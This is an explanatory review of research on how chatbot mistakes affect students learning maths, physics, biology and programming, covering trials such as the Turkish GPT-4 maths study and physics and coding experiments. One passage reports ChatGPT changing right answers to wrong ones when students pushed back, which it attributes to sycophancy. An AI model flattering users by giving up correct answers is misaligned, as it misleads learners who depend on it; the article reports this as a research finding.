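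McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) tested the method with 390 US middle school students learning decimals on a computer. Half found, explained and corrected mistakes in worked solutions, while the other half solved problems and explained their own solutions. The program told both groups whether their work was right. The groups did equally well on a test straight afterwards, but a week later the students who had corrected mistakes scored about a third of a standard deviation higher, though they had liked the lessons less.

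If the benefit of working through a mistake appears only after a week, chatbot studies that test students immediately can miss it. An immediate test may also fail to show whether any harm lasts, since a student can repeat a wrong method from memory straight after a lesson and then either forget it or keep using it.

Mistakes don't help all students equally. Große and Renkl (2007) gave people learning probability correct solutions only or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Those who already knew a fair amount did better on unfamiliar problems after studying the mixture. Those who knew little did better with correct solutions. A student has to know roughly what a correct probability calculation looks like to find a mistake in one, and marking the errors did help these students.

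In these lessons, students know that a solution contains a mistake, have to explain it and can find out whether their correction is right. Usually none of this is true when a chatbot makes an error in homework help. Even when Li and colleagues asked people to report errors and paid a bonus, participants had only a 15% chance of reporting one.

Steinbach and colleagues may have accidentally created something closer to an erroneous worked example. When feedback is wrong every time, learners are likely to start looking for the mistakes. If that is why the learners improved, the result doesn't contradict the harm in the statistics lesson, because learners in the Steinbach study were mostly aware of the errors and those in the statistics lesson mostly weren't.

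Confusion alone probably isn't enough for students to learn from an error. A student who thinks two explanations can't both be right may go back to her notes and work out why, or she may give up. In the classroom studies, searching for the mistake is part of the lesson, which helps students work it out. A student whose chatbot contradicts her textbook outside class doesn't get that help.

### The Turkish trial

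Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots in maths lessons at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, aged roughly 14 to 17, took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's maths.

In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Students then worked on practice problems and took a test on similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the test counted towards their grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, whose sessions differed only during practice.

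One group had textbooks and notes but no laptops. A second also had GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave the full solution when a student asked. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions to offer hints without giving the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

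The scores below are out of 100. They come from taking the average scores of the group without a chatbot and adding the effects estimated in Bastani and colleagues' 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Group | Practice | Test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than students without a chatbot but 17% worse on the test, a gap of about five marks, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same on the test. The GPT Base students didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better on the test than those without a chatbot.

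GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it on all 57 practice problems. They asked it "What is the answer?", the question students asked most, ten times for each problem. At least part of the method was wrong in 42% of its answers, and another 8% used the right method but made arithmetic errors.

Bastani and colleagues think the lower test scores came mainly from copying, not from these errors. A student who copies an answer gets no practice at solving the problem, even if the answer is correct. Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer or just repeated the question, and few had a conversation in which they did neither. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that students tend to use standard chatbots as "an answer machine" (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, 2026).

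The researchers looked for signs of the two kinds of harm by comparing problems on which GPT-4 made many errors with problems on which it made few. Errors clearly affected students' scores during practice. Their estimates imply that, compared with having no chatbot, GPT Base raised a student's score by about 36 points on a problem it always got right and lowered it by about 9 points on a problem it always tackled with a wrong method.

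Each test problem had a matching practice problem, so if wrong methods had misled students, the test scores should have shown a similar pattern. The researchers found no significant sign of one. They also expected students who read the solutions to catch arithmetic slips more easily than faulty methods, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. They concluded that students were copying the solutions without reading them.

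The evidence for copying is good, but it doesn't rule out harm from errors. In the published estimates, GPT Base lowered test scores by 3.5 points on problems it always got right. Wrong methods, which it gave 42% of the time on average, account for a further 1.2 points, and arithmetic errors for 0.8. The total is 5.5 points, almost exactly the overall drop, so errors would account for over a third of it.

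This split is very uncertain. The effect of wrong methods could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of about 2, and even the 3.5-point drop without any errors could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to show that GPT Base lowered test scores, but not how much its mistakes contributed.

A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which problems GPT-4 got wrong. It tended to fail on harder ones, where students may also be most tempted to copy. Comparing against students without a chatbot accounts for some of the differences between problems, but it can't account for the possibility that the same student uses a chatbot differently on hard problems than on easy ones.

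Comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor also doesn't show whether the errors or the copying caused the harm. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions but didn't give them to students, so its users met fewer errors and also had less chance to copy. To separate the two causes, the trial would have needed a chatbot that freely gave students correct answers. Copying would have been to blame if its users had done as badly on the test as those with GPT Base, and the errors would have been to blame if they had done as well as the students without a chatbot.

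Copying may also have protected students from learning wrong methods. A student who copies only a wrong final answer loses the practice mark, but she doesn't learn the faulty reasoning behind it and so doesn't bring a new misconception to the test. Students who read GPT Base's explanations carefully could have been misled more than the average result would indicate, and they may have included the more conscientious students.

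Today's chatbots make far fewer errors on school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023, so if errors caused most of the harm in Turkey, better models have already removed much of it. But if most of the harm came from copying, better models may make things worse, because a student who copies from an accurate chatbot gets high homework marks and has less reason to stop. FutureEd, a US education think tank, described a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that AI leads students to skip the thinking that produces learning.

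The Turkish result also complicates Li's advice to save chatbots for revision. The students in the trial were revising topics already covered in class, and those with GPT Base still did worse on the test. Knowing the basics may help students spot errors only if they read the chatbot's answers.

### A tutoring experiment from 2026

An AI tutor can also help students recover from their own errors. In Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues' *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), students used an AI tutor during online maths practice. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to return to a correct answer. They also spent longer on questions where they got help.

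The effect on a later test was weaker. Results were best when Oreopoulos and colleagues combined the tutor with a requirement that students master a skill by getting three answers right in a row. Even then, the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material students had practised. The students made the mistakes in this study, so the results show how a tutor can help after a student's error but not what happens when the tutor makes one.

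## What happens in physics and other sciences?

Physics students often accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but few researchers have tested whether those students understand less physics afterwards. In 2023, undergraduates agreed with more than half of ChatGPT's mistakes even though they had the answer key. In a 2026 study, however, engineering students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions they saw. In the trials that tested learning, students who used a chatbot usually gained more than those who didn't. There is much less evidence on chemistry and biology.

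### Fluent explanations of the wrong physics

Errors in physics can be hard to spot because many wrong ideas fit everyday experience. For example, friction stops a shopping trolley soon after you stop pushing it, so the mistaken idea that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving seems obvious.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot what horizontal force acts on a 0.2 kg ice hockey puck after it leaves the stick, if the puck slides at a steady 5 m/s and friction is ignored. In this invented example, the chatbot might answer that the puck carries the stick's forward force with it and keeps moving until that force runs out. The answer is fluent and agrees with what she has seen on real ice.

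She can check it with Newton's second law (net force equals mass times acceleration). A forward force of 1 N would accelerate the puck at 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 m/s², and it would reach 10 m/s after one second. But the puck's speed is steady in the question, so the net force on it must be zero. She can also ask what is pushing the puck, since the stick no longer touches it.

A chatbot can also reach the right number from a wrong principle. If a pupil pushes a crate with a force of 20 N and it slides at a steady speed, a chatbot might say the friction is 20 N "because every action has an equal and opposite reaction". The number matches the answer in the back of the textbook, but the reason is wrong. Action and reaction act on different objects, whereas the push and the friction both act on the crate. They are equal here only because the crate isn't accelerating.

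Changing the numbers exposes this mistake. If the pupil pushes with 30 N, the friction stays at about 20 N and the crate accelerates at 1 m/s². If the chatbot's reasoning were right, friction would also rise to 30 N, and no push could make a crate speed up.

Real chatbots have made similar mistakes. *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions* (Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt) tested an early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, on standard physics and chemistry questions. Its answers were consistent with a sound knowledge of the theory, but it often applied the theory wrongly, with many of the same misconceptions as students. *From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example from GPT-4o, which wrote that "the sled goes in a straight line for a moment". This is true, but the sled would keep going straight for much longer, and the wording could lead a student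 to think that motion fades by itself.

Some chatbot errors result from incomplete prompts. Mirza and Rebello (2025), in *Help or Hype*, studied 49 US community college students in 2024 and 2025. In one problem, a student throws a firecracker from a platform, wind gives it a constant horizontal acceleration, and it lands directly below the student. ChatGPT often got the direction of the acceleration wrong when students left details out of their prompts. A student can catch that error without algebra, because a firecracker that accelerated away from the platform could not land beneath it.

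### Early studies of trust in ChatGPT

*Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) tested 39 university students in Germany on four problems from the Physics Olympiad, a competition for high school students. The participants were about 23 on average and studied physics or other technical subjects. For 30 minutes, 27 could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 12 could use Google.

| | ChatGPT | Search engine |
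|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 12 | 1.04 | 1.83 |
| Highest score | 6 | 4 |
| Students who scored zero | 12 of 27 | 1 of 12 |
| Queries that copied the question unchanged | 42% | 4% |

The search group mostly looked up formulas or parts of a calculation. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of the final answers came from ChatGPT and 28% were the students' own. One student said, "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it." Others said they looked for contradictions in ChatGPT's reasoning, and some left more of the work to ChatGPT as time ran out.

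The students also rated many of ChatGPT's replies, and they rated 47% of these as good, although physicists judged only about 22% to be correct. Krupp and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 57% and describe it as the share of all ChatGPT's answers that students wrongly believed. That share can't be larger than the 47% that students rated as good. The published figures are consistent if 57% is the share of good-rated answers that were wrong.

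On that reading, students gave a good rating to about 35% of the wrong answers and 91% of the right ones. So they could often tell the two apart, but this didn't help them much because they still had to solve a hard problem after rejecting ChatGPT's answer. The Estonian students had the same difficulty with their maths puzzles.

The low scores are a poor guide to ordinary homework because the researchers deliberately chose problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve directly. They later suggested the problems might have been too hard. They also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning students at random, and most of the search group took part online. The groups scored similarly on a physics test beforehand, but other differences between them could have affected the result.

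In the ChatGPT group, students who did better on that first test also tended to score higher on the Olympiad problems. How much physics they thought they knew made no clear difference to their scores. This supports the suspicion that the French study of science tasks found no benefit from prior knowledge because it measured students' confidence rather than their actual knowledge.

*Students' perceptions of using ChatGPT in a physics class*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, describes a 2023 study of 40 US undergraduates with an average age of 21. ChatGPT was new to nearly all of them. After an exam on light and radioactivity, students could earn back marks by asking ChatGPT up to ten of the questions they had got wrong and saying whether they agreed with its answers. They already had the answer key, and the instructions warned them that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

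ChatGPT got 307 of the 362 questions right, or 85%. The students agreed with 295 of the right answers, but also with 30 of the 55 wrong ones. Nineteen students agreed with every answer, although only 82% of the answers they got were right. Perhaps some didn't look at the key, or had little interest in disputing answers once they had done enough to earn the marks.

Asking ChatGPT more questions often made its answers worse. Students reported 41 occasions when it changed its answer, and on 34 of them it went from right to wrong. The assignment may have encouraged this, because it told students to give ChatGPT their own wrong answer whenever it disagreed with them, and a sycophantic model is likely to accept that answer.

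The evidence from school physics in this period is more limited. For *Generative AI as a lab partner*, Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger (2024) watched 19 Swedish high school students use GPT-3.5 in March 2024 during an experiment in which sound waves hold a small object in the air. The researchers made some instructions vague so that students would need ChatGPT's help. They concluded that ChatGPT could help with some of the students' questions, but that students need support and training to use it well.

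Kilde-Westberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 102 undergraduates judged four answers to each of three physics problems. For each problem, ChatGPT had written the three wrong answers and the researchers had written the right one. How well students judged the answers depended closely on how much of the relevant physics they knew.

### GPT-5.1 and engineering students

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, and students' ability to judge its answers. They gave the model, which OpenAI released in November 2025, questions from two standard tests of basic physics. One was the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice mechanics test whose wrong options match common misconceptions, and the other was a similar test on electricity and magnetism.

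The researchers sent GPT-5.1 a screenshot of each question 100 times, in a fresh conversation each time.

| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 20 | 26 |
| Answers that were wrong | 24% | 43% |
| Questions right every time | 11 | 11 |
| Questions wrong every time | 3 | 2 |

These error rates may be higher than students would see in ChatGPT, because GPT-5.1 had to answer with a single letter, without writing out its working. It also had to read the question and any diagram from an image. Its accuracy varied by question, from completely reliable on about half of them to nearly always wrong on a few.

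On two of the mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option all 100 times. A student who asked again to check the answer would have got the same wrong answer, and might have become more confident in it. Asking again is more useful when the model's answers vary. On some questions, GPT-5.1's answers were split between two or three options, so a second attempt would often have given a different answer.

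In the second part of the study, 38 engineering students at one US university read four of GPT-5.1's solutions, each with an answer and a short reason. Without using AI tools, they said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were. The students were all at least 18 and had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism.

| Solution | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
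|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

Overall, the engineering students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones, so under-reliance was the more common problem. Their pooled d′ was about 2.2, compared with about 0.5 for the Estonian school students. These results are more encouraging than Deutsch and Oca's conclusion that engineering students don't reliably detect hallucinations.

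Suppose these students judged 100 mechanics answers from GPT-5.1, 24 of them wrong. At the same rates, they would accept about two of the wrong answers and reject about 16 of the right ones. A student who rejects a right answer could replace it with a misconception of her own.

School students would probably do worse. These students had studied the subject at university, and the survey, unlike homework, asked them to judge every solution. It also asked how good they thought they were at detecting hallucinations, so they had reason to expect some. Only two of the solutions were wrong, so the detection rate depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

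The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Most were highly confident in their judgements, including several who accepted a wrong solution. Students who rejected correct solutions ranged from unsure to very sure.

Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (correlation −0.36). Students who were more confident in their ability to detect hallucinations also tended to do worse, but that result could more easily be due to chance. The researchers counted accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones together, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions, so the correlation doesn't show that frequent users are more gullible. They may have been too suspicious, too trusting or weaker at physics.

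### What happened when students took a physics test

Krupp, Ding, Deutsch and their colleagues didn't test what students understood afterwards. In most trials that compared test scores before and after lessons, students with a chatbot did better, though several of these trials were weak.

Alneyadi and Wardat (2023) compared 122 eleventh-graders studying electromagnetism in the United Arab Emirates. The 58 who could use ChatGPT improved from 59.6 to 67.5 on a physics test, while the 64 who had ordinary lessons improved from 59.5 to 62.0.

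The paper contradicts itself too often for those figures to be very reliable. It gives the length of the trial as both four weeks and twelve. It gives the maximum test score as 25, but reports averages of around 60. The ChatGPT group's scores on the three parts of the test rose by a combined 17 points, but its total score rose by only eight. The researchers also assigned whole groups instead of individual students, so a better teacher could explain the difference.

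*Making a revolution in physics learning in high schools with ChatGPT* reports another positive result from the Emirates, on Newton's second law. The two groups came from different schools, so the same doubt applies.

*Effectiveness of AI-assisted game-based learning on science learning outcomes* (Chen and Chang, 2024) reports a better-designed trial in Taiwan, which randomly assigned 202 seventh-graders to three versions of an educational game. One had no chatbot, one had ChatGPT, and one had ChatGPT with examples of questions to ask. The game taught Newtonian mechanics, according to *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025), a review of school studies.

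*Exploring the Benefits of Chatbots Game-based Learning in Science Learning Outcomes* (Chen, 2023) gives scores for what appears to be the same trial, which used GPT-3.5. Students who had ChatGPT and the example questions averaged 49.1 out of 100 on the final test, compared with 44.5 for those who had only the game. The test had 16 questions, so the difference was less than one correct answer.

Chen reports no significant gain for students who had ChatGPT without the examples, although Sivenas describes both ChatGPT groups as ahead. In interviews, students without the examples said they found it hard to start asking questions because they knew too little about the topic. Beginners may find it as hard to get a useful answer as to get a true one.

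None of these trials distinguished students who encountered errors from those who didn't. At best, they show that ChatGPT's help outweighed any harm from its mistakes. Those mistakes could still have left some students with misconceptions.

Weijers and colleagues looked more closely at the errors. They ran a trial with 165 students on an introductory university physics course in North America and analysed the results of 141. Students first took a version of the Force Concept Inventory. One group then talked to GPT-4o about each question they had got wrong, while the other talked to it about the history of physics. The researchers had told students to treat the chatbot as a fallible peer that could get up to 40% of questions wrong.

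| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their wrong answers | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed the history of physics | 51.5% | 62.7% |

Students who discussed their mistakes with GPT-4o finished 10.5 percentage points ahead, a large difference for a session of up to 40 minutes. Six physics graduate students then assessed all 822 conversations about wrong answers. Nearly a fifth contained at least one false statement, and 36% contained something ambiguous or misleading. In 11% of the conversations, GPT-4o explained the main concept inaccurately.

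Students appeared to accept the explanation in 92% of the conversations, but the graders thought students had accepted a wrong account of the main concept in only 6%. On the second test, students did about equally well on a concept whether GPT-4o had explained it clearly, inaccurately or not at all. Weijers and colleagues suggest that students learned mainly from thinking a question through and discussing it. That would also fit the maths experiment in which people improved even though all their feedback contained errors.

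This is the best evidence in physics that a chatbot can help students despite making mistakes, but it doesn't show that the mistakes are harmless. The researchers had given GPT-4o the correct answer to each question, so even a muddled explanation usually led to the right option. When a student asks a chatbot about her homework, it doesn't have the correct answers. When GPT-4o had to answer the first test without them, it got only 59% right with written descriptions of the diagrams and 49% with the diagrams themselves.

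The inaccurate explanations also weren't assigned at random, and there were only about 90 of them, too few to rule out a modest effect. Students took the second test straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the gains or any new misconceptions lasted. All the students had heard the warning about errors, so the trial can't show whether the warning made them more careful.

### Chemistry and biology

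Explanations in other sciences can also combine a right answer with a wrong reason. In another invented example, a student asks why a human sperm cell has 23 chromosomes when most body cells have 46, and a chatbot replies that a cell simply splits in two and each half gets 23. The number is right, but the cell actually copies its DNA and then divides twice, producing four sperm cells. If the student remembers that there are four, she can see that a single split isn't enough.

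Students may encounter more chatbot errors in chemistry than in biology. On the 2026 Chinese exam papers described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got about twice as many chemistry questions wrong as biology questions. Those figures don't measure how well students notice the errors.

Two studies have tried ChatGPT with secondary science students. *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT as a Substitute Teacher* involved 39 eleventh-graders learning chemistry in the United Arab Emirates, too few to measure a small difference reliably. *Improving biology learning in high school with ChatGPT* (2025) compared two groups of Moroccan students before and after they studied genetics, including meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs.

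As in the physics trials, comparing groups can't show what a particular error did to students. A student who believed the wrong account of sperm cells would still answer "23" if a test asked only for the number of chromosomes.

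## What happens when students learn programming?

Programming students can check a chatbot's code by running it, which exposes many errors within seconds. Even so, Taiwanese high school students who learned C++ with ChatGPT had lower test scores and less confidence than students who learned without it. Across ten studies of programming lessons, students who used AI did much better than other students on tests that allowed it and about the same on tests that didn't. Chatbot errors caused some of the difficulties, but poor planning and copying seem to have mattered at least as much.

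### What running the code can show

A program with a missing bracket usually won't run, and the error message often points to the right area, whereas a mistake in a history essay triggers no such warning. But code can also run without an error message and still be wrong.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a function in Python, a common first programming language, that works out the average of a list of marks. It writes this:

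```
def average(marks):
    return sum(marks) / len(marks)
```

The obvious test, `average([4, 6, 8])`, correctly gives 6.0. Testing `average([])` exposes the fault, because an empty list makes the function divide by zero and the program stops. A student will only try this if she thinks of a class that has no marks yet.

The chatbot might then suggest returning 0 for an empty list. That prevents the crash, but a class that hasn't taken the test would seem to have failed it. Before the student can test this case, she has to decide what the right result is, perhaps a message that there are no marks, because running the code only shows her what it returns.

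Code can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. In an exercise used in a US study, a program reads whole numbers until the user types 0, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. A program that adds the numbers up instead of counting the positives and negatives can pass an easy test.

| Numbers typed before the 0 | Correct result | Result from adding them up |
|---|---|---|
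| 4, 7, −2 | More positive | More positive |
| 100, −1, −2 | More negative | More positive |

Tests are least useful when the code is correct but the chatbot's explanation of it is wrong. For example, a chatbot might write `for i in range(5)` to repeat something five times, and explain that `i` counts from 1 to 5. The loop runs five times, so the program works, but `i` goes from 0 to 4. The student may not discover the error until she uses `i` in a calculation.

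It helps if students choose the tests before looking at the chatbot's code and work out the expected results by hand. Otherwise, they can easily assume that whatever the code produces is right. If the chatbot also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, a review of recent research, Mahmoud (2026) recommends tests as one independent check on AI output, and thinks students need repeated practice with output that is subtly wrong or correct for the wrong reason.

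### A C++ course in Taiwan

*The effectiveness of ChatGPT in assisting high school students in programming learning* (Yang, Hsu and Wu, 2025) compared students who learned with ChatGPT to students who learned by conventional methods, 153 in total. The C++ course lasted six weeks, according to Sivenas. One group used ChatGPT for the last three weeks, after three weeks of training. This group ended with lower achievement and self-efficacy than the other, and reported less "flow", the feeling of being absorbed in a task.

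The students took the final test without AI, so it measured what they could do alone. But the study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in ways other than their use of ChatGPT. Three weeks is also a short time to learn both a programming language and how to get useful help from a chatbot.

Sivenas reports that Yang and colleagues blamed ChatGPT's errors, its unclear explanations and students' over-reliance on it. Over-reliance seems to mean depending on ChatGPT too much in general, not just accepting its wrong answers. All three could lower test scores, so we can't tell from comparing the two groups how much each contributed.

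Interviews give some idea of what went wrong. In *The Era of Learning Programming Through Program*, Yang (2024) spoke to 76 second-year students at a high school in northern Taiwan who had used ChatGPT in programming lessons. They may be the ChatGPT group from the same experiment, since 76 is almost exactly half of 153, but Yang doesn't say so.

These students complained that they had to keep rephrasing their questions and that some explanations went beyond what they had learned. Some felt that they missed out on the thinking when they got direct answers. Yang suggests that students may also have lost confidence because they gave the AI credit for their success. Yang doesn't list wrong answers among the problems.

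The interviews don't rule out harm from hallucinations that students missed, but they better support the other two explanations, that the answers were unclear and that students depended too much on ChatGPT.

In *Student-AI Interaction* (2024), a study of an introductory programming course, one student copied the task descriptions into ChatGPT and pasted in its answers. She completed every task, but her score for self-efficacy (confidence in her own ability) fell from 2.58 to 1.75. Another student's score rose from 4.00 to 4.75. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the first fits Yang's explanation.

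Confidence isn't a reliable sign of learning either. *ChatGPT enhanced self regulated learning in programming education* (2025), a study of 83 participants, reports benefits for motivation and self-efficacy but no significant difference in programming knowledge.

### How typical the Taiwanese result is

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming lessons, including the Taiwanese one, with 1,069 participants in total. Six of the studies were with university students and four with school students. The table gives the effect of using AI in standard deviations.

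| Final test | Average effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI allowed | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| All studies | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

The Taiwanese result is therefore worse than average, but the average effect on tests taken without AI is close to zero. The large gain on tests taken with AI mostly shows that people write better programs with help. Maier and colleagues found no clear difference between school and university students, though four school studies are too few to rule one out.

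Results for ChatGPT across all subjects look much better. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) reports an average gain of 0.57 standard deviations, and 0.93 among middle and high school students. Programming may be unusually hard to learn with a chatbot because the chatbot can do the whole exercise.

But the averages for other subjects may also be too high. Mahmoud describes a 2026 meta-analysis in which Boolzen and colleagues also found an average benefit across science, technology and maths studies. When they adjusted for positive results being published more often, the evidence favoured no overall effect.

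### Stronger and weaker beginners

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 beginners at a small US university write the positive-or-negative program in C++. The students had 35 minutes and could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types. The researchers tracked their eye movements and asked them to think aloud.

Of the 21 students, 20 finished but 10 struggled. Those who struggled accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 25% for the others. One strong student ignored most of the suggestions, many of which were misleading, and finished in under seven minutes. Another accepted the third of them that did exactly what was needed and finished in five. These two students stood out for how well they chose suggestions rather than how many they rejected.

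Copilot seriously misled two students. It suggested that one of them use five variables to store numbers. The student deleted the fifth and assumed the user would always type exactly four numbers. The finished program passed one of the 25 automatic tests.

The other student accepted a line of code that added the numbers up instead of counting them. The student fixed this after rereading the problem, but the counts were still wrong because the program didn't set the counters to zero at the start. ChatGPT's hints pointed to the wrong part of the program. It even advised going back to adding up the numbers, and later wrote that the code looked correct. It identified the real fault only after the student replied that the program still wasn't counting negative numbers.

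In both cases, running the program showed that something was wrong but not what. A student can test a chatbot's diagnosis as well as its code. If ChatGPT's diagnosis is a faulty loop, she can print the counters just before the loop starts. If they aren't zero, the program has a fault before the loop.

These students should have known that AI makes mistakes, because their professor had used Copilot and ChatGPT in class from the first day and frequently discussed their misleading and incorrect answers. The discussions didn't protect everyone. They may still have helped, but there was no comparison class to show whether they did.

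The tools' errors were only part of the problem. Prather and colleagues classed two of the ten struggling students as misled by the tools. Six had rushed the planning and got lost in the code, and several found Copilot's constant suggestions distracting. One student misread the exercise and wrote a program about odd and even numbers, and Copilot made the mistake worse by filling in code for the wrong problem.

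The paper's title implies that AI widens the gap between students, but one session can't show this. The researchers observed a gap, but they had no similar students working without AI to compare against. The closest comparison is an earlier study that used the same exercise before these tools were available. In that study, 11 of 31 students failed to finish, compared with one of 21 here, so the gap in finished programs probably shrank.

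Prather and colleagues worry more about a gap in understanding. They think most of the struggling students wouldn't have finished without AI, and that these students believed they understood more than they did. This is plausible given what the students did and said, but nobody tested them afterwards without the tools.

Later research supports the more modest claim that prior knowledge matters. Mahmoud cites two 2026 reviews, covering 72 and 64 studies, in which prior knowledge and over-reliance repeatedly influenced the results. Mahmoud relies on the same 21 students for the more specific finding that stronger beginners ignore bad suggestions while weaker ones follow them. That finding still needs testing with a larger group and with school students.

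### When GPT-4o knew more than the students, and when it knew less

A chatbot can also help the students who know less. Stamatakis and colleagues, whose tests of models' accuracy appear earlier, also tested 70 master's students on two computing courses in Germany. They showed 39 of them GPT-4o's answers and explanations. The questions were multiple-choice, so the students had no code to run. In each course, one group answered the questions alone, then again with GPT-4o's answers in front of them.

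| Course | Students in group | GPT-4o's score | Students alone | Students with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data visualisation | 11 | 90% | 81% | 85% |
| Computer vision | 9 | 84% | 95% | 94% |

On the data visualisation course, seven of the 11 students improved and two got worse. On the computer vision course, nobody improved and two got worse. With such small groups, none of the effects was statistically significant in the researchers' main analysis.

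Stamatakis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's answers may support students with less prior knowledge and unsettle those with more. Both groups moved towards GPT-4o's answers, and a simpler explanation is that this raises a student's score if GPT-4o does better than she does and lowers her score if GPT-4o does worse. If so, a weak student could gain marks from a chatbot without judging its answers well.

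Students may also have remembered the chatbot's answers. Another group on the data visualisation course took the test with GPT-4o's answers, then repeated it without them. They still agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time, compared with 65% for students who never saw its answers. Most of GPT-4o's answers were right, so remembering them did little harm, but students could remember wrong answers just as well.

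### Learning by correcting a chatbot's code

Teachers can also use faulty code deliberately, much as maths teachers use erroneous worked examples. *AI-Generated Errors as a Learning Tool*, by Sakibayev, Sakibayeva and Toybazarov, describes a trial of this in a C++ club that takes 40 second-year students a year at a university in Kazakhstan. One year's students had to find and correct deliberate errors in code from ChatGPT. The previous year's students had explained ChatGPT's code and then improved or extended it.

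Some of the errors, such as missing semicolons, stopped the code from running. Others affected its logic. In one exercise, a wrong comparison could put a new item in the wrong place in a sorted structure. Students took an exam after each of ten topics, and the table shows their average marks out of 10.

| | Corrected errors | Improved or extended code |
|---|---|---|
| First subgroup | 7.8 | 6.2 |
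| Second subgroup | 9.3 | 7.3 |

The students who corrected errors did better in both subgroups, although the two years' students had scored about the same on the entrance exam. But one year's students were tested on finding errors in code, while the other year's were tested on improving or extending it. Finding a missing semicolon may be easier than making a program faster.

The subgroups also differed a lot. Among the students who corrected errors, the second subgroup scored 1.5 marks more than the first, a difference about as large as the method's apparent benefit in the first subgroup. The result is promising for teachers who want to try the exercise, but it isn't good evidence that correcting errors works better than other practice.

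As in other lessons with deliberate mistakes, the students knew there were faults to find, so the result provides little evidence about errors they meet by accident. Sakibayev and colleagues also kept the code short enough to fit on one screen, while a chatbot can produce a much longer program.

Another way to make students do more of the work is to have them teach the chatbot. In *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT* (2024), people who taught programming to a ChatGPT agent later wrote clearer and more readable code than people who learned from online videos. Errors are easier to find in readable code, though it can still be wrong.

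### Younger pupils and block-based coding

Research with school pupils has mostly looked at how they feel about chatbots. Sivenas describes a study in which 109 Moroccan secondary students used an educational chatbot while learning Logo, a simple programming language, and reported more motivation and less stress. *ChatGPT Practices of High School Students in Programming Education* (2026) examined whether 53 ninth-graders intended to use ChatGPT for programming and how aware they were of its benefits and drawbacks.

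No published study seems to have measured how often children notice wrong hints in a block-based language such as Scratch, where they build programs by snapping coloured blocks together. The blocks only fit in certain ways, which prevents most of the errors that would stop a typed program from running, so the mistakes that remain are mainly in the logic.

Suppose a child is making a game in which a cat should turn round when it touches a wall. A chatbot tells her to put the "if touching" block before the "forever" loop instead of inside it. The blocks fit together and the game runs, but the program checks for the wall only once, at the start, so the cat walks through it.

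A child can easily see that the cat is in the wrong place, just as the children doing the coloured-grid puzzles could see GPT-4o's mistakes. Working out which block to move is harder. The child may also take longer to notice a fault that appears only sometimes, such as a score that goes wrong when the cat touches two things at once.

### What stronger coding models have changed

The models in most of these studies are now out of date. Maier and colleagues note that current models get nearly full marks on established coding benchmarks and match or beat most human developers. They should rarely fail on a beginner's exercise like the one that tripped up the US students. Coding agents, which can run commands and edit several files, can also test their code and fix many errors before a student sees it.

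That doesn't settle what should happen when a list is empty, or whether the student described the problem correctly. It also doesn't guarantee that a beginner can follow the code. In the US study, ChatGPT gave two students a type of loop their class hadn't covered. One of them couldn't fit it into a half-finished program and eventually pasted in ChatGPT's whole solution.

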